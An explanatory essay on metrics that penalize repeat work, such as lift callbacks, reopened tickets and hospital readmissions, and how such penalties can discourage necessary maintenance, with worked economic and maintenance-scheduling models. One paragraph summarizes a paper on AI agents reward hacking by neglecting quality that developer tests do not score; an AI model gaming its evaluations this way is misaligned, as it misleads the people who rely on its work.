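# Metrics that penalize repeat work, and the maintenance they discourage

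## What repeat-based metrics count, and what maintenance is

A repeat-based metric is a score that gets worse when the same person, asset or problem comes back within a set time, called the counting window. For example, IT support desks track reopened tickets, repair firms track second visits, and Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, tracks patients who return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A return even one day after the window closes has no effect on the score.

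Passenger lifts show why the definition of "comes back" matters. Under Singapore's 2016 regulations, as summarized in the Building and Construction Authority's *Building Maintenance and Strata Management (BMSM) requirements*, a contractor must service an ordinary lift at least once a month, and more often if the manufacturer recommends it. A mechanic on that schedule returns to the same lift at least twelve times a year, even if it never breaks down.

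Lift companies also score maintenance on returns, but on a narrower kind. A callback, according to Ehoff (2010), in *Diagnostic Tools For The Elevator Business*, is a problem that makes the customer call and obliges the technician to go back before the next scheduled visit. The usual statistic is the mean time between callbacks, and a longer time is better:

mean time between callbacks = number of lifts × days in the period ÷ number of callbacks

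In Ehoff's example, a company looks after 100 lifts for 30 days and receives 50 callbacks, which gives an average of 60 days between callbacks for each lift. The formula excludes scheduled visits. If each lift also had one routine service that month and the company counted every visit, the total would be 150 visits and the figure would drop to 20 days, with no change in the mechanics' work.

### Maintenance before and after a failure

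The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical engineering, publishes a vocabulary of maintenance terms that other industries also use. Its general entry, *maintenance* (2015), covers all technical and management actions meant to keep an item in working condition or restore it to that condition. The narrower terms divide this work by when it is done and what triggers it.

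Preventive maintenance is done before a failure. Electropedia's *preventive maintenance* (2024), an entry in the online International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, defines it as work to "mitigate degradation and reduce the probability of failure". Corrective maintenance is done after a failure to restore function. IADC Lexicon's *Corrective Maintenance*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, reproduces the International Electrotechnical Commission's wording, which defines it as work done after a fault is detected.

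Condition-based maintenance is preventive maintenance based on an assessment of the item's physical state. That assessment can come from a person's observation or from monitoring equipment, according to Electropedia's *condition-based maintenance* (2024). On a lift, greasing the machinery every month is scheduled preventive work, replacing a guide roller because it has begun to vibrate is condition-based, and freeing a jammed door is corrective.

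Many metrics exempt "planned" visits, but "planned" does not mean "preventive". The vibrating roller needs a preventive visit that nobody had scheduled, so a rule that exempts only scheduled work may still count it as a return. Scheduled work is not always purely preventive either. According to a note in Electropedia's entry for *scheduled maintenance* (2024), it can reveal a need for corrective work.

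Electropedia also has an entry for *software maintenance* (2015), which covers changes that remove faults, improve performance or adapt the software to a new environment. A program does not wear out like a roller, but it can need more work when the systems around it change, even if the original work was sound.

### Four metrics and their counting rules

Most repeat-based metrics measure the share of jobs followed by a qualifying return. They differ in which returns qualify. The table lists four of these metrics.

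The reopen rate follows the Scottish Housing Regulator's *ARC technical guidance* (2025), which applies it to cases of damp and mould in rented homes. An IT service desk computes the same fraction with tickets. The repeat-incident count is a telephone measure from the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Service Objectives for Regulated Local Exchange Telephone Companies and Competing Local Providers*. IBM's *What is first-time fix rate (FTFR)?* provides the general definition of the first-time-fix rate. The *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* page from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, provides the readmission rules.

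| Metric | Formula | Counting window | What counts as the same problem | Planned visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reopen rate | Reopened cases ÷ resolved cases × 100 | The reporting year in Scottish housing; a local setting at IT desks | Damp or mould that needs more work after the landlord has judged the case complete | Do not count |
| Repeat-incident count | Repeat trouble reports ÷ telephone lines × 100 | Differs between regulators | Another fault report on the same line | Do not count, because only customers' reports do |
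| First-time-fix rate | Jobs completed on the first visit ÷ all completed jobs × 100 | None in the general definition; the reporting year in Scottish housing | The same job, or a defect in the same repair | No general rule; do not count in Scottish housing |
| 30-day readmission rate | Discharges followed by an unplanned readmission ÷ all discharges × 100 | 30 days from discharge | Any return of the same patient to an acute care hospital, whatever the diagnosis | Some do not count |

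The Scottish window closes at the end of the reporting year, so a case resolved in the first month has most of a year in which to reopen, while one resolved in the last week has only days. The landlord also decides when a case is complete, and so when it can reopen. However, the regulator asks for a breakdown of reopened cases by main cause (condensation, structural problems or other issues), which is more informative than a single percentage.

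North Carolina's objective is no more than 1.0 repeat report per 100 lines, alongside a limit of 4.75 initial reports. The code treats faults on different lines as separate troubles even when one damaged cable caused them. A second call about a fault the company has not yet cleared counts toward neither total. Because the measure counts customers' reports of malfunctions, an engineer can inspect a line every week without affecting the score.

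Telephone regulators do not all define a "repeat" the same way. In Oregon, a trunk-line blockage that recurs within two months of the carrier restoring service is a continuation of the original blockage, according to the Public Utility Commission's *Service Quality Reports*.

The first-time-fix rate is the most loosely defined of the four. In IBM's example, technicians complete 160 of 200 service calls on the first visit, for a rate of 80 percent. The definition has no counting window. If a repair fails three weeks later, the effect on the score depends on whether the firm logs the new call as part of the old job.

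The Scottish Housing Regulator has a stricter version called "right first time". It subtracts repairs that tenants report again in the same reporting year, but does not penalize jobs that the contractor planned from the start to spread over several visits. Landlords also leave out work they will do as part of cyclical or planned maintenance. They exclude "complex repairs as determined by the landlord" too, which gives them some control over their own scores.

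Hospital readmission has the broadest definition of repeat work. If a patient goes home after treatment for heart failure and is admitted two weeks later with a broken hip, the second stay counts as a readmission, even if it is at a different hospital.

The figures in *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare’s Planned Readmissions Measure* (2017) allow a simple calculation. Across 131 hospitals there were 143,054 initial admissions and 16,116 readmissions within 30 days, a raw rate of 11.3 percent. Medicare's rules classed 1,252 of those readmissions as planned. Without them the rate is 10.4 percent. (For payment purposes the agency does not use this raw rate; it compares each hospital's predicted readmissions with the number expected.)

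Horwitz, Grady and colleagues warn in *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Planned Readmissions* that counting planned readmissions could discourage hospitals from giving appropriate care to patients who are due for a necessary procedure. Their algorithm uses the diagnosis and procedure codes on insurance claims to identify these readmissions so they can be removed. It always treats some readmissions as planned, including those for maintenance chemotherapy, on the grounds that they are desired or inevitable even without a fixed date.

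Sorting returns this way accurately is hard. To test the algorithm, reviewers read the charts of 634 readmissions at seven hospitals. Only 51.6 percent of the readmissions it had labeled planned were actually planned, and it found only 45.1 percent of all the planned ones. A revised version did slightly better, at 58.7 and 49.8 percent. The two kinds of error largely cancel in the overall rate, so they affect a hospital's total only slightly, but the label on any one patient's return is unreliable. Horwitz and colleagues also did not try to identify avoidable readmissions, because even experts who read the charts struggle to agree on which were avoidable.

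### Why organizations count returns

Despite these difficulties, there is good reason to count returns, because many of them reveal poor work. A tenant who reports the same leak twice has probably had a bad repair. Recording the second report takes the landlord almost no effort, while judging the first repair directly would take an inspection.

There is some evidence from lifts that callbacks reflect the quality of maintenance. Koshak reports in *Improving Maintenance with Technology* that a large US university with 669 lifts averaged more than 6.5 equipment-related callbacks per lift per year. The university then adopted a contract that required monthly visits, listed the tasks for each visit, and withheld money for tasks left undone. Callbacks fell to 1.5 per lift per year, and after ten years the average was 2.1.

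Koshak co-founded the company behind the software that tracked the tasks, and the before-and-after comparison had no control group. *The Importance of Call-Backs*, an article in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes a similar fall, from 6.3 to 2.5 callbacks per unit across about 600 units. The numbers are so close that the two accounts may concern the same lifts, so perhaps they should not count as independent evidence. Still, the size of the drop is hard to explain if callbacks had little to do with maintenance.

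Callbacks are still a noisy signal. In more than half of those remaining at the university, the mechanic arrived to find the lift running, often with nothing to correct. Elevator World recommends removing such nuisance calls from the data, but notes that passengers frustrated by a faulty lift are more likely to damage it, so some calls that look like misuse result from poor maintenance.

Callbacks also depend on the design, age and usage of the equipment, which Ehoff lists as influences that a maintenance company cannot directly alter. An aging lift will need more adjustment each year, so its callback record can worsen even under a competent mechanic.

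### From a number to an incentive

How much these flaws matter depends on what an organization does with the score. The mildest use is to monitor it. Ehoff found that lift companies generally shared the mean time between callbacks only with their own managers, in part because they feared customers would misread it and sue. When the score is only monitored, a manager can ask what caused a bad figure and disregard it if the building had a flood.

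Setting a target puts pressure on the person responsible for the number, even without a financial incentive. In *Mastering Maintenance KPIs*, Madden describes a lift firm whose managers reviewed repeat callbacks every week, and he advises firms to set a target for each measure. He also recommends that managers enter the figures by hand, because this makes them want to see the numbers on track.

Contracts can also set targets. The Louisiana Division of Administration's *Minimum Equipment Performance Standards and Preventive Maintenance Required Under the Contract* sets a standard of four to possibly six callbacks a year for a group of passenger lifts, excluding nuisance calls. It also requires inspections twice a month, so a contractor who met the callback standard by staying away would not be complying with the contract.

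Some buyers don't want to specify visits in this way. Singapore's regulator, BCA, encourages "outcome-based" contracts in its *Periodic maintenance requirements*. These contracts specify performance results instead of prescribed tasks, but BCA's minimum servicing rules still apply.

The strongest step is to attach money to the score. CMS cuts a hospital's Medicare payments when its readmissions are too high, and the cut applies to all of the hospital's Medicare discharges that year, whatever the patient's condition. The university in Koshak's account also used money, but it withheld payment for missed maintenance work and used callbacks only to check the result.

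Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The law applies to optimizers, which are people, organizations or programs that choose actions to improve a score. Examples include a lift mechanic who plans the week around a callback figure, a hospital that reorganizes its discharge process to avoid a payment cut, and scheduling software that compares thousands of possible service timetables and selects the one with the fewest expected returns. Optimizers tend toward actions that improve the score whatever their motives, so even a mechanic who cares a great deal about passengers will tend to do the same as software that cannot care at all.

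An optimizer can reduce return visits by doing the first job better, as the metrics' designers intend, or by skipping visits that the machine or patient needs. The central question is when penalizing return visits reduces bad work and when it reduces needed work.

Koshak does not give the earlier visiting schedule for the university lifts, but he describes intervals of three to six months as common in the trade. If mechanics came every three months, each lift received four scheduled visits and about 6.5 callbacks a year, or 10.5 visits in all. Under the new contract, each received twelve scheduled visits and 1.5 callbacks, or 13.5 in all. A penalty on every visit would therefore favor the old arrangement, even though the lifts broke down far more often under it, whereas a penalty on callbacks alone would favor the new one.

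## When a return shows failure and when it was always needed

Better work last time might have prevented a callback to a jammed lift door, but not the monthly service visit. A return is a repeat failure if doing the first job as well as possible, with the knowledge, tools and parts available at the time, would have prevented it. Otherwise, it is a necessary return.

The test is counterfactual. It compares what happened with something that did not happen, but a record covers only what happened. *Planned, Related or Preventable* (2017), an editorial by one of the developers of Medicare's algorithm for planned readmissions, describes two patients who return to hospital with worsening heart failure. One has just eaten a large fast-food meal. The other takes her medicines, weighs herself daily and watches her diet, but her heart is pumping less and less well. The first return was probably preventable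 and the second probably was not, yet their insurance claims look identical. Some people would not blame the hospital even for the first return if its staff had warned the patient about salty food.

Chance also makes it hard to tell which returns show failure. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients return after ordinary care, and 20 would return after the best care. If the better care never causes a return, about ten of the 30 returns happened because ordinary care fell short. A doctor with all 30 charts may still be unable to pick out the ten, because better care would have lowered everyone's risk a little. Comparing groups of patients can therefore reveal failures that can't be identified from individual charts.

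### The argument for counting returns

Repeat-based metrics rest on the argument that a return means the problem was not solved, that an unsolved problem means the work was poor, and that fewer returns therefore mean better work.

A return doesn't show that the earlier work failed if the person has come back with a different problem. In *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews*, new, unrelated conditions were among the main causes of the readmissions that reviewers judged non-preventable. Counting only returns for the same fault, as the Scottish repair measure does, reduces this error, but someone then has to decide what counts as the same fault. The absence of a return is ambiguous too, since a customer may have given up or gone to another firm.

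The second step assumes that good work would have solved the problem. Doctors can manage chronic heart failure but usually cannot cure it. Good work can even cause a return, for example when a correctly chosen drug has a side effect that nobody could have predicted. In *Preventability of unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge*, reviewers linked 201 of 430 readmissions (47 percent) to the earlier care, but considered only 56 (13 percent) preventable.

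The third step holds only if the number of necessary returns stays the same. Supporters of these metrics can reasonably reply that rates can be informative even when single cases are not. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients, and 80 patients at each will have to come back whatever the staff do. Poor care brings back another 20 at one hospital and 40 at the other. The readmission rates are 10 and 12 percent, which ranks the hospitals correctly even though most returns at both were necessary.

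The ranking is reliable only if the hospitals have similar patients. If the better hospital treats sicker people, and 110 of them have to come back, its rate rises to 13 percent and it looks worse than its neighbor. Medicare therefore compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for its patients.

Evidence from eleven Ontario hospitals suggests that a hospital's raw return rate can be a poor guide to its rate of avoidable returns. The share of patients who returned urgently within six months ranged from 7.5 to 22.5 percent across the hospitals. Reviewing physicians judged that only 1.2 to 3.7 percent of patients had an avoidable return, and hospitals with more returns overall did not reliably have more avoidable ones. Eleven hospitals are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two rates, and return rates adjusted for how ill the patients were might be a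 better guide.

Even a fair comparison can mislead once hospitals respond to it. The hospital with 120 returns could match its neighbor's 10 percent rate by improving its care or by turning away 20 of the 80 patients who needed to come back.

### Failure demand and value demand

Call centers also have to tell one kind of return from another. In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, Seddon (2009) describes spending three days as a consultant in the mid-1980s listening to calls at Dec Direct, which sold computer equipment by phone. About half the calls were about poor service, such as a wrong delivery or a confusing bill. He came to call this failure demand, or demand caused by "a failure to do something or do something right for the ...". Its opposite is value demand, which his publisher's page about him, Triarchy Press' *John Seddon*, describes as what the service exists to provide.

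Failure demand only partly overlaps with repeat failure. A resident who asks why nobody collected her old sofa creates failure demand even if she has never called before, while one who renews a parking permit every year creates value demand each time.

Seddon also judges failure by the design of the whole service. In one of his examples, a council's benefits staff tell a claimant that his council tax will change, but the council keeps chasing him for the tax, so he calls to ask why. If the benefits clerk did everything possible, the call was a necessary return as far as the clerk's work goes. It was still a failure by the council, which could have dealt with the benefit and the tax together. The counterfactual test therefore gives a clear answer only once someone has specified whose work is being judged.

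In 2008 the UK government turned the idea into a performance measure for English councils, National Indicator 14 (NI 14), called "avoidable contact". The official data page, *NI 014* from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, gives two different definitions. Its title defines the measure as the proportion of contact "of low or no value to the customer", while its summary defines it as the total number of contacts relative to the number of resolved requests. A council with 100 contacts, 30 of them avoidable, and 60 resolved requests would score 30 percent under the title's definition and 167 percent under the summary's. The summary's definition has the advantage that nobody has to judge which contacts were avoidable.

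Copeland, a council in north-west England, judged 30 percent of its contacts avoidable one year and 33 percent the next, according to *NI 14* (Fawcett, 2010), a paper by the council's customer services manager. The manager considered the recording system slow and inaccurate. In the benefits service, staff classed 40 percent of contacts as avoidable, mostly under the label "clarification required". That label could cover someone confused by a badly written letter, a claimant asking what happened next, or someone asking how to claim.

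There was also disagreement about which contacts to count. Wired-Gov reported that Socitm, an association of public-sector IT managers, wanted councils to include every phone or counter enquiry about something available on their websites. Under that rule, a call about bin collections from someone without internet access would count as avoidable, even if the caller got a quick, correct answer.

Seddon thought the government had misunderstood his idea. He objected that the official guidance offered examples instead of a definition, which would lead to arguments about what to include. The guidance also gave detailed advice on sample sizes. Seddon thought councils should look for failures that recur predictably, because only those can be prevented. He also thought a target would make matters worse by encouraging managers to look good. He describes a county council that reported a "suspiciously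 low" 15 percent because its managers had classed failures as value demand. He also found managers who had instructed staff to tell customers not to call back.

That last tactic reduces the number of contacts without solving anything. But Seddon does not show how common it was, and he had a competing method to sell. He also gives no data for his claim that 80 or 90 percent of contacts with some councils and police forces are avoidable. Much of the gap between 15, 33 and 90 percent probably comes from who classified the calls. Fawcett's paper supports the complaint about classification, and its criticism carries some weight because Fawcett wanted to keep the measure.

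The government had dropped NI 14 by mid-2010. That October it replaced all the national indicators with a single list of data that councils had to supply, as *Councils' red tape cut as 4,700 Whitehall targets slashed* (2010) announced. The government said it wanted to reduce the burden of reporting and give councils more control, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether NI 14 had improved services. Copeland's manager asked for £9,000 to continue with a better recording system, in which staff would choose from specific reasons such as "customer did not understand letter", which a council can act on by rewriting the letter.

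### How clinicians judge preventable readmissions

Hospital charts are far more detailed than call logs, so the counterfactual test should work better on them. *Preventability and Causes of Readmissions in a National Cohort of General Medicine* (Auerbach, Kripalani and colleagues, 2016) reports on 1,000 unscheduled readmissions within 30 days at twelve US academic medical centers. The researchers interviewed the patients, surveyed their physicians and collected the patients' records. Two physicians then reviewed each case together and rated on a six-point scale how likely it was that the readmission could have been prevented. The reviewers judged 269 of the 1,000 readmissions potentially preventable.

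The reviewers compared each patient's care with an "ideal health system", which included features the patient's hospital did not have. If a patient returned because no clinic could offer an appointment, the reviewers counted the readmission as preventable. This standard is stricter than the best initial care possible at the time, so 26.9 percent may overstate the share of returns that show failure.

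The study also shows that problems during the first hospital stay do not cause every preventable return. The reviewers thought efforts during that stay might have prevented 140 of the 269 preventable returns, or 14 percent of all readmissions. Other problems arose after the patient went home, or in the emergency department before readmission. In 34 of the preventable cases, the reviewers identified problems with the decision to readmit, such as admitting a patient who may not have needed a bed. All of these returns count toward the readmission rate of the hospital that discharged the patient.

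*Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France* calculated how often reviewers agreed, which Auerbach and colleagues did not. Four independent reviewers assessed each of 108 unplanned readmissions. All four agreed in 51 cases, or 47.2 percent, judging 50 of those readmissions unavoidable and one avoidable.

The French researchers then used a latent class model, a statistical method that estimates both the true answer and each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of votes. It classed 15 readmissions (13.9 percent) as avoidable. It estimated that the least sensitive reviewer recognized 20 percent of avoidable cases and the most sensitive 99 percent. These figures need some caution because they are based only on the reviewers' votes, with no independent record of which readmissions were avoidable.

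Published estimates of the share of readmissions that are preventable range from 5 to 79 percent, according to *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews*, which found 28 percent. The estimates vary partly because studies define "preventable" differently. *How do studies assess the preventability of readmissions?* found that most studies did not explicitly define the term, and one gave its reviewers no specific guidelines so that they could draw on their different backgrounds.

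Still, the reviews described here estimate that 13 to 28 percent of unplanned returns to hospital are preventable. This suggests that most are necessary, although nobody knows exactly how many.

### How Medicare's algorithm sorts readmissions

Medicare's algorithm removes only planned readmissions, so using it does not require settling such disagreements. *Planned, Related or Preventable* describes planned readmissions as easier to define than preventable ones, and CMS (2013) says they are generally not a signal of quality.

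The algorithm sorts each readmission in three steps:

1. If the patient came back for a type of care that is always planned, such as maintenance chemotherapy, the readmission is planned.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a procedure that hospitals often schedule in advance, such as a hip replacement. If there is none, the readmission is unplanned.
3. If there is such a procedure, the main diagnosis decides. An acute diagnosis, such as a heart attack, makes the readmission unplanned. Any other diagnosis makes it planned.

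The third step can wrongly class a readmission as planned when an urgent procedure appears with a diagnosis that does not sound urgent. For example, a patient may need an immediate operation to open a blocked heart artery, while the claim lists only coronary artery disease. In *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare’s Planned Readmissions Measure*, 723 of the 1,252 readmissions that the algorithm had classed as planned carried an "urgent" or "emergent" admission code. If all 723 were unplanned, the unplanned readmission rate in that sample would rise from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. A later version of the algorithm removed several heart procedures that had caused frequent errors.

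Some cases are unclear even with the full story. The editorial describes a patient with gangrene who goes home on antibiotics, with a plan to return if they fail. The antibiotics fail, and the patient comes back for an amputation. Doctors might reasonably disagree about whether to call the return planned.

Letting hospitals tell Medicare which returns they had planned would invite relabelling, which means recording a return under a category that the metric does not count. Medicare already has discharge codes for newborns and heart attack patients whose readmission is planned. The codes do not specify when or why the patient will return, so Medicare cannot tell whether the next admission is the planned one. One concern in the editorial is that hospitals could attach such a code to every discharge.

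A more basic limitation is that a return can be unplanned but necessary, or planned but avoidable. A patient whose heart failure worsens despite excellent care needs to return, but the measure counts that unplanned return against the hospital. *Readmissions at a Public Safety Net Hospital* found examples of both kinds among 153 readmissions at a US public hospital. The approximate numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

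| Type of readmission | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 34 | 15 |
| Unscheduled | 70 | 34 |

Exempting every scheduled return would correctly remove 34 necessary returns from this hospital's score. It would also remove 15 avoidable ones, which happened largely because patients had limited access to expensive, non-emergency procedures. About two thirds of the 104 returns still in the score would be necessary ones.

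### Five kinds of recurring work

Dialysis is perhaps the clearest example of a necessary return. A machine filters the blood of a patient whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week. Waste and fluid build up again between sessions, so the patient has to return however well each session is done. A successful kidney transplant would end the need for dialysis, but the test is based on the best treatment available at the time, and many patients have no donor kidney. Most people receive dialysis as outpatients, so the sessions do not count as hospital readmissions. A score that counted them would improve if patients missed treatment they need to stay alive.

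Worsening heart failure is harder to classify, because the disease may have progressed on its own or the hospital may have failed to prescribe a drug. A reviewer would need to know what treatment the patient received, whether she could follow it, and how fast the disease was progressing. In many cases, the reviewer will still only be able to estimate how likely each cause is.

Whether work on a website's security certificate shows failure depends on when it is done. A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine site, and it expires on a fixed date. Renewing it before that date is preventive maintenance and a necessary return, since the engineer who installed the last certificate could not have made it permanent. If nobody renews it and visitors start to see security warnings, the emergency repair is a repeat failure. A metric that counts every job on the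 certificate scores a team that renews on time the same as one that waits for the warnings.

When a disk repeatedly fills with logs, the files in which a program records its activity, the first repair was usually poor. An engineer can delete the old files and restore service within minutes, but the disk will fill again if the program keeps writing at the same rate. A better repair would make the computer delete or archive old logs automatically. If the first engineer had permission to make that change but didn't, the second full disk is a repeat failure. If the law requires the company to keep every log on that machine, someone will have to add storage from time to time, and those visits are necessary.

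The last case is a worn part that a manufacturer could redesign. Suppose a lift's guide roller wears out every year, and the mechanic always replaces it well and on time. These returns are necessary for the mechanic, because no better roller is available. But if the manufacturer could have made one that lasts five years, four of every five replacements result from poor design. Seddon makes a similar point about potholes. Where they form predictably, he counts residents' reports as failure demand, even though they look like value demand, because the council could have organized its repairs around the pattern.

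### Removing the work altogether

A return can therefore be necessary today and still be worth eliminating. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, call this kind of operational work "toil". Toil is manual, repetitive work that a machine could do. It leaves the service no better, and it grows as the service grows. Google's stated goal is to keep toil below half of each engineer's time, so that the rest can go to improvements, including ones that make the toil unnecessary.

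The main reason to automate certificate renewal is that the manual work grows with the number of websites. If each website needs one hour of certificate work a year, 100 websites need 100 hours and 1,000 websites need 1,000 hours. Working more carefully wouldn't reduce that much. A program that renews certificates automatically might take 200 hours to write and would save most of the 1,000 hours every year.

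The best argument for penalizing necessary returns along with repeat failures is that a metric that exempts routine work gives a team little reason to automate it. Similarly, a manufacturer that never pays for replacement rollers has little reason to improve them. Seddon reports that faults on power and phone lines fell by about 40 percent when companies made engineers responsible for their own areas and gave them all the fault data. Previously, the engineers had often earned points for each type of repair. Seddon does not name the companies or describe how they measured the change. He attributes the improvement to the redesign and argues that targets cannot remove failure demand.

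Not all recurring work is toil, however. An inspection that depends on an experienced mechanic's judgment is hard to automate, and dialysis must continue even though it is repetitive. Automation also needs maintenance. For example, a program that renews certificates can break when the company that issues them changes its systems.

A team can also avoid the penalty either by removing the need for work or by not doing work that is still needed. A team that has automated its certificate renewals and a team that has stopped renewing certificates will both record zero manual renewals, and their scores will be identical until the certificates expire.

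## How a penalty on visits changes the best maintenance schedule

An engineer who stops renewing certificates has more time for work that managers do measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an influential economic model of this choice. In the model, an employer hires a worker for a job with several parts, only some of which are easy to measure, and must decide how strongly to tie pay to those parts.

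### Measured and unmeasured work

Consider a factory worker who makes parts and also looks after the machine. The employer can count the parts but can't tell how well the worker cares for the machine. The model then works as follows:

1. The employer offers a fixed wage plus a piece rate, which is an extra payment for each unit of measured output.
2. The worker decides how much time to spend on each task. More time on one task usually makes time on the other more tiring.
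3. Measured output depends partly on luck, so a higher piece rate makes the worker's income less predictable.
4. The employer looks for the piece rate that produces the largest total gain, after subtracting the cost of the worker's effort and of this risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so a worker on a fixed wage still gives the machine some care. A higher piece rate draws hours into making parts and away from the machine. The best rate takes this loss into account:

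best piece rate = (B₁ − B₂ × d) ÷ (1 + risk adjustment)

B₁ is the value of an extra hour spent making parts, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour of machine care. The term d is the number of hours of care the worker gives up for each extra hour on parts. The risk adjustment is zero if the employer can measure output perfectly.

Suppose the employer can count parts perfectly, an hour on parts is worth 10, an hour of machine care is worth 8, and each extra hour on parts takes half an hour from care. The best piece rate is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6, whereas an employer who ignored the machine would pay 10. If an hour of care were worth 24, the formula would give −2. A negative piece rate doesn't help if the worker can respond by producing less, so the employer should then pay no piece rate, even though it can count the parts perfectly.

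The term d can also be negative, which happens if oiling the machine makes the rest of the work less tiring. A reward for output then encourages more care, and the best piece rate is higher than 10. In this model, measuring one task harms another only if the two compete for the worker's time and attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which a contractor remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. If an hour of either task is equally tiring, any bonus for finishing on time will lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed payment is best.

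### Pay and the care of assets

The paper applies this argument to maintenance, warning that piece rates may lead workers "to abuse shared equipment or to take inadequate care of it". Output is easy to count, but the value a machine loses through neglect is hard to measure, and accountants mostly use fixed depreciation schedules instead. When the company owns the machine and needs both output and care, the best contract for an employee in the model is a fixed wage.

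Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. At the time, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory because franchisees, unlike employed managers, have a stake in the long-term value of the business. But it is only indirect evidence about maintenance, since it compares pay arrangements rather than the condition of the equipment.

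Companies can also have one person operate the machine and another maintain it, so that paying the operator by the piece doesn't draw effort away from maintenance. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that tasks cannot always be separated. A lift mechanic, for example, may notice a worn roller while repairing a door.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort, such as computing time, among several aspects of quality, but its developer's tests score only some of them. If the scores influence the agent at all, it puts less effort into the unscored aspects than the developer would want. This gap tends to widen as agents gain more tools, because developers have to test combinations as well as single tools, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 tools to 190 with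 20. The proof concerns an idealized agent, so it does not show how large the effect is in real systems.

In both papers, the problem is that the score leaves out some useful work. A repeat-based metric that counts planned visits can do more damage, because each maintenance visit worsens the maintainer's score. How much maintenance this discourages depends on what the visits cost and what they prevent.

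### The best schedule without a penalty

In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (1960), Barlow and Hunter looked for the maintenance schedules that keep equipment running for the largest share of the time. They showed that the same schedules also minimize cost if one reads the terms of the equations as costs.

In one of their policies, a mechanic renews the machine at fixed intervals, making it as good as new each time. If the machine fails between renewals, the mechanic does a minimal repair, which gets it running but leaves it as likely to fail again as it was just before the breakdown. Freeing a jammed lift door without replacing the worn roller is roughly a minimal repair.

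Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, gives the general formula for the cost of this policy. One adds the cost of a renewal to the expected cost of the repairs before the next one, then divides by the length of the interval. If the risk of failure rises in proportion to the machine's age, the cost per month is:

C(T) = [p + r(T/s)²] ÷ T

T is the number of months between planned visits, p is the cost of a planned visit, and r is the cost of a failure, including the repair. The expected number of failures between planned visits is (T/s)², so s is the interval over which the machine would fail once on average. A short interval wastes money on planned visits and a long one leads to too many failures. The cost is lowest when:

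T = s × √(p/r)

Suppose s is 12 months, a planned visit costs 1 and a failure costs 4. The best interval is 12 × √(1/4) = 6 months. The machine then gets two planned visits a year and fails 0.5 times a year on average, so the mechanic makes an average of 2.5 visits a year. The planned visits cost 2.0 a year and the failures cost another 2.0, for a total of 4.0.

Small mistakes in the schedule add little to the total cost, which is still less than 4.1 at an interval of five or seven months. Mistakes about costs also have a fairly small effect. A manager who thought a failure cost 2 instead of 4 would choose an interval of about 8.5 months, which would raise the true cost by 6 percent.

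### Adding a penalty to every visit

The figures below come from an illustrative calculation that adds a penalty on visits to Nakagawa's formula. Neither Barlow and Hunter nor Nakagawa considers such a penalty. In the second row, the maintainer loses 5 for every visit, planned or not. In the third, the maintainer cares only about making as few visits as possible. In the fourth, the maintainer loses 5 for every failure but nothing for planned visits. The true cost excludes the penalty, which uses no parts or labor.

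| What the maintainer minimizes | Months between planned visits | Planned visits a year | Failures a year | All visits a year | True cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 6.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.0 |
| True cost plus 5 for every visit | 9.8 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.04 | 4.5 |
| Number of visits | 12.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.0 |
| True cost plus 5 for every failure | 4.0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 4.3 |

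A penalty of 5 on every visit lengthens the best interval from 6 to 9.8 months. A manager who looked only at the visit count would see an 18 percent improvement, from 2.50 to 2.04 a year, but failures would rise by 63 percent and the true cost by 12 percent.

If only the number of visits matters, the interval between planned visits lengthens to 12 months and failures double. The maintainer still makes the yearly visit because skipping it would cause enough breakdowns to raise the total number of visits. Even a score that counts all visits alike therefore leaves some reason to do maintenance, if the maintainer looks far enough ahead. When equipment decays slowly, the breakdowns caused by a skipped visit can come after the period the maintainer considers.

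The penalty has this effect because it makes the two kinds of visit look more alike. Without it, a failure costs four times as much as a planned visit. With it, the maintainer pays 9 for a failure and 6 for a planned visit, so a failure is only one and a half times as expensive. For a penalty of k on every visit, the best interval becomes:

T = s × √[(p + k)/(r + k)]

As k grows, the ratio approaches one and the interval approaches s. The penalty lengthens the interval whenever a failure costs more than a planned visit, which is the usual reason for doing preventive maintenance. If a planned renewal costs 4 and a failure only 1, a penalty of 5 on every visit instead shortens the best interval from 24 months to about 14.7.

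The effect also depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 1 per visit lengthens the best interval from six months to 7.6 months but raises the true cost by only about 3 percent. A buyer could penalize both kinds of visit without changing the schedule by keeping the penalties proportional to the visits' true costs. For example, penalties of 5 for each failure and 1.25 for each planned visit would leave the best interval at six months.

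These results do not depend on the exact rate of wear. If expected failures grow with the cube of the interval instead of the square, the best interval without a penalty is again six months. A penalty of 5 on every visit lengthens it to 8.3 months, and the true cost again rises by about 12 percent.

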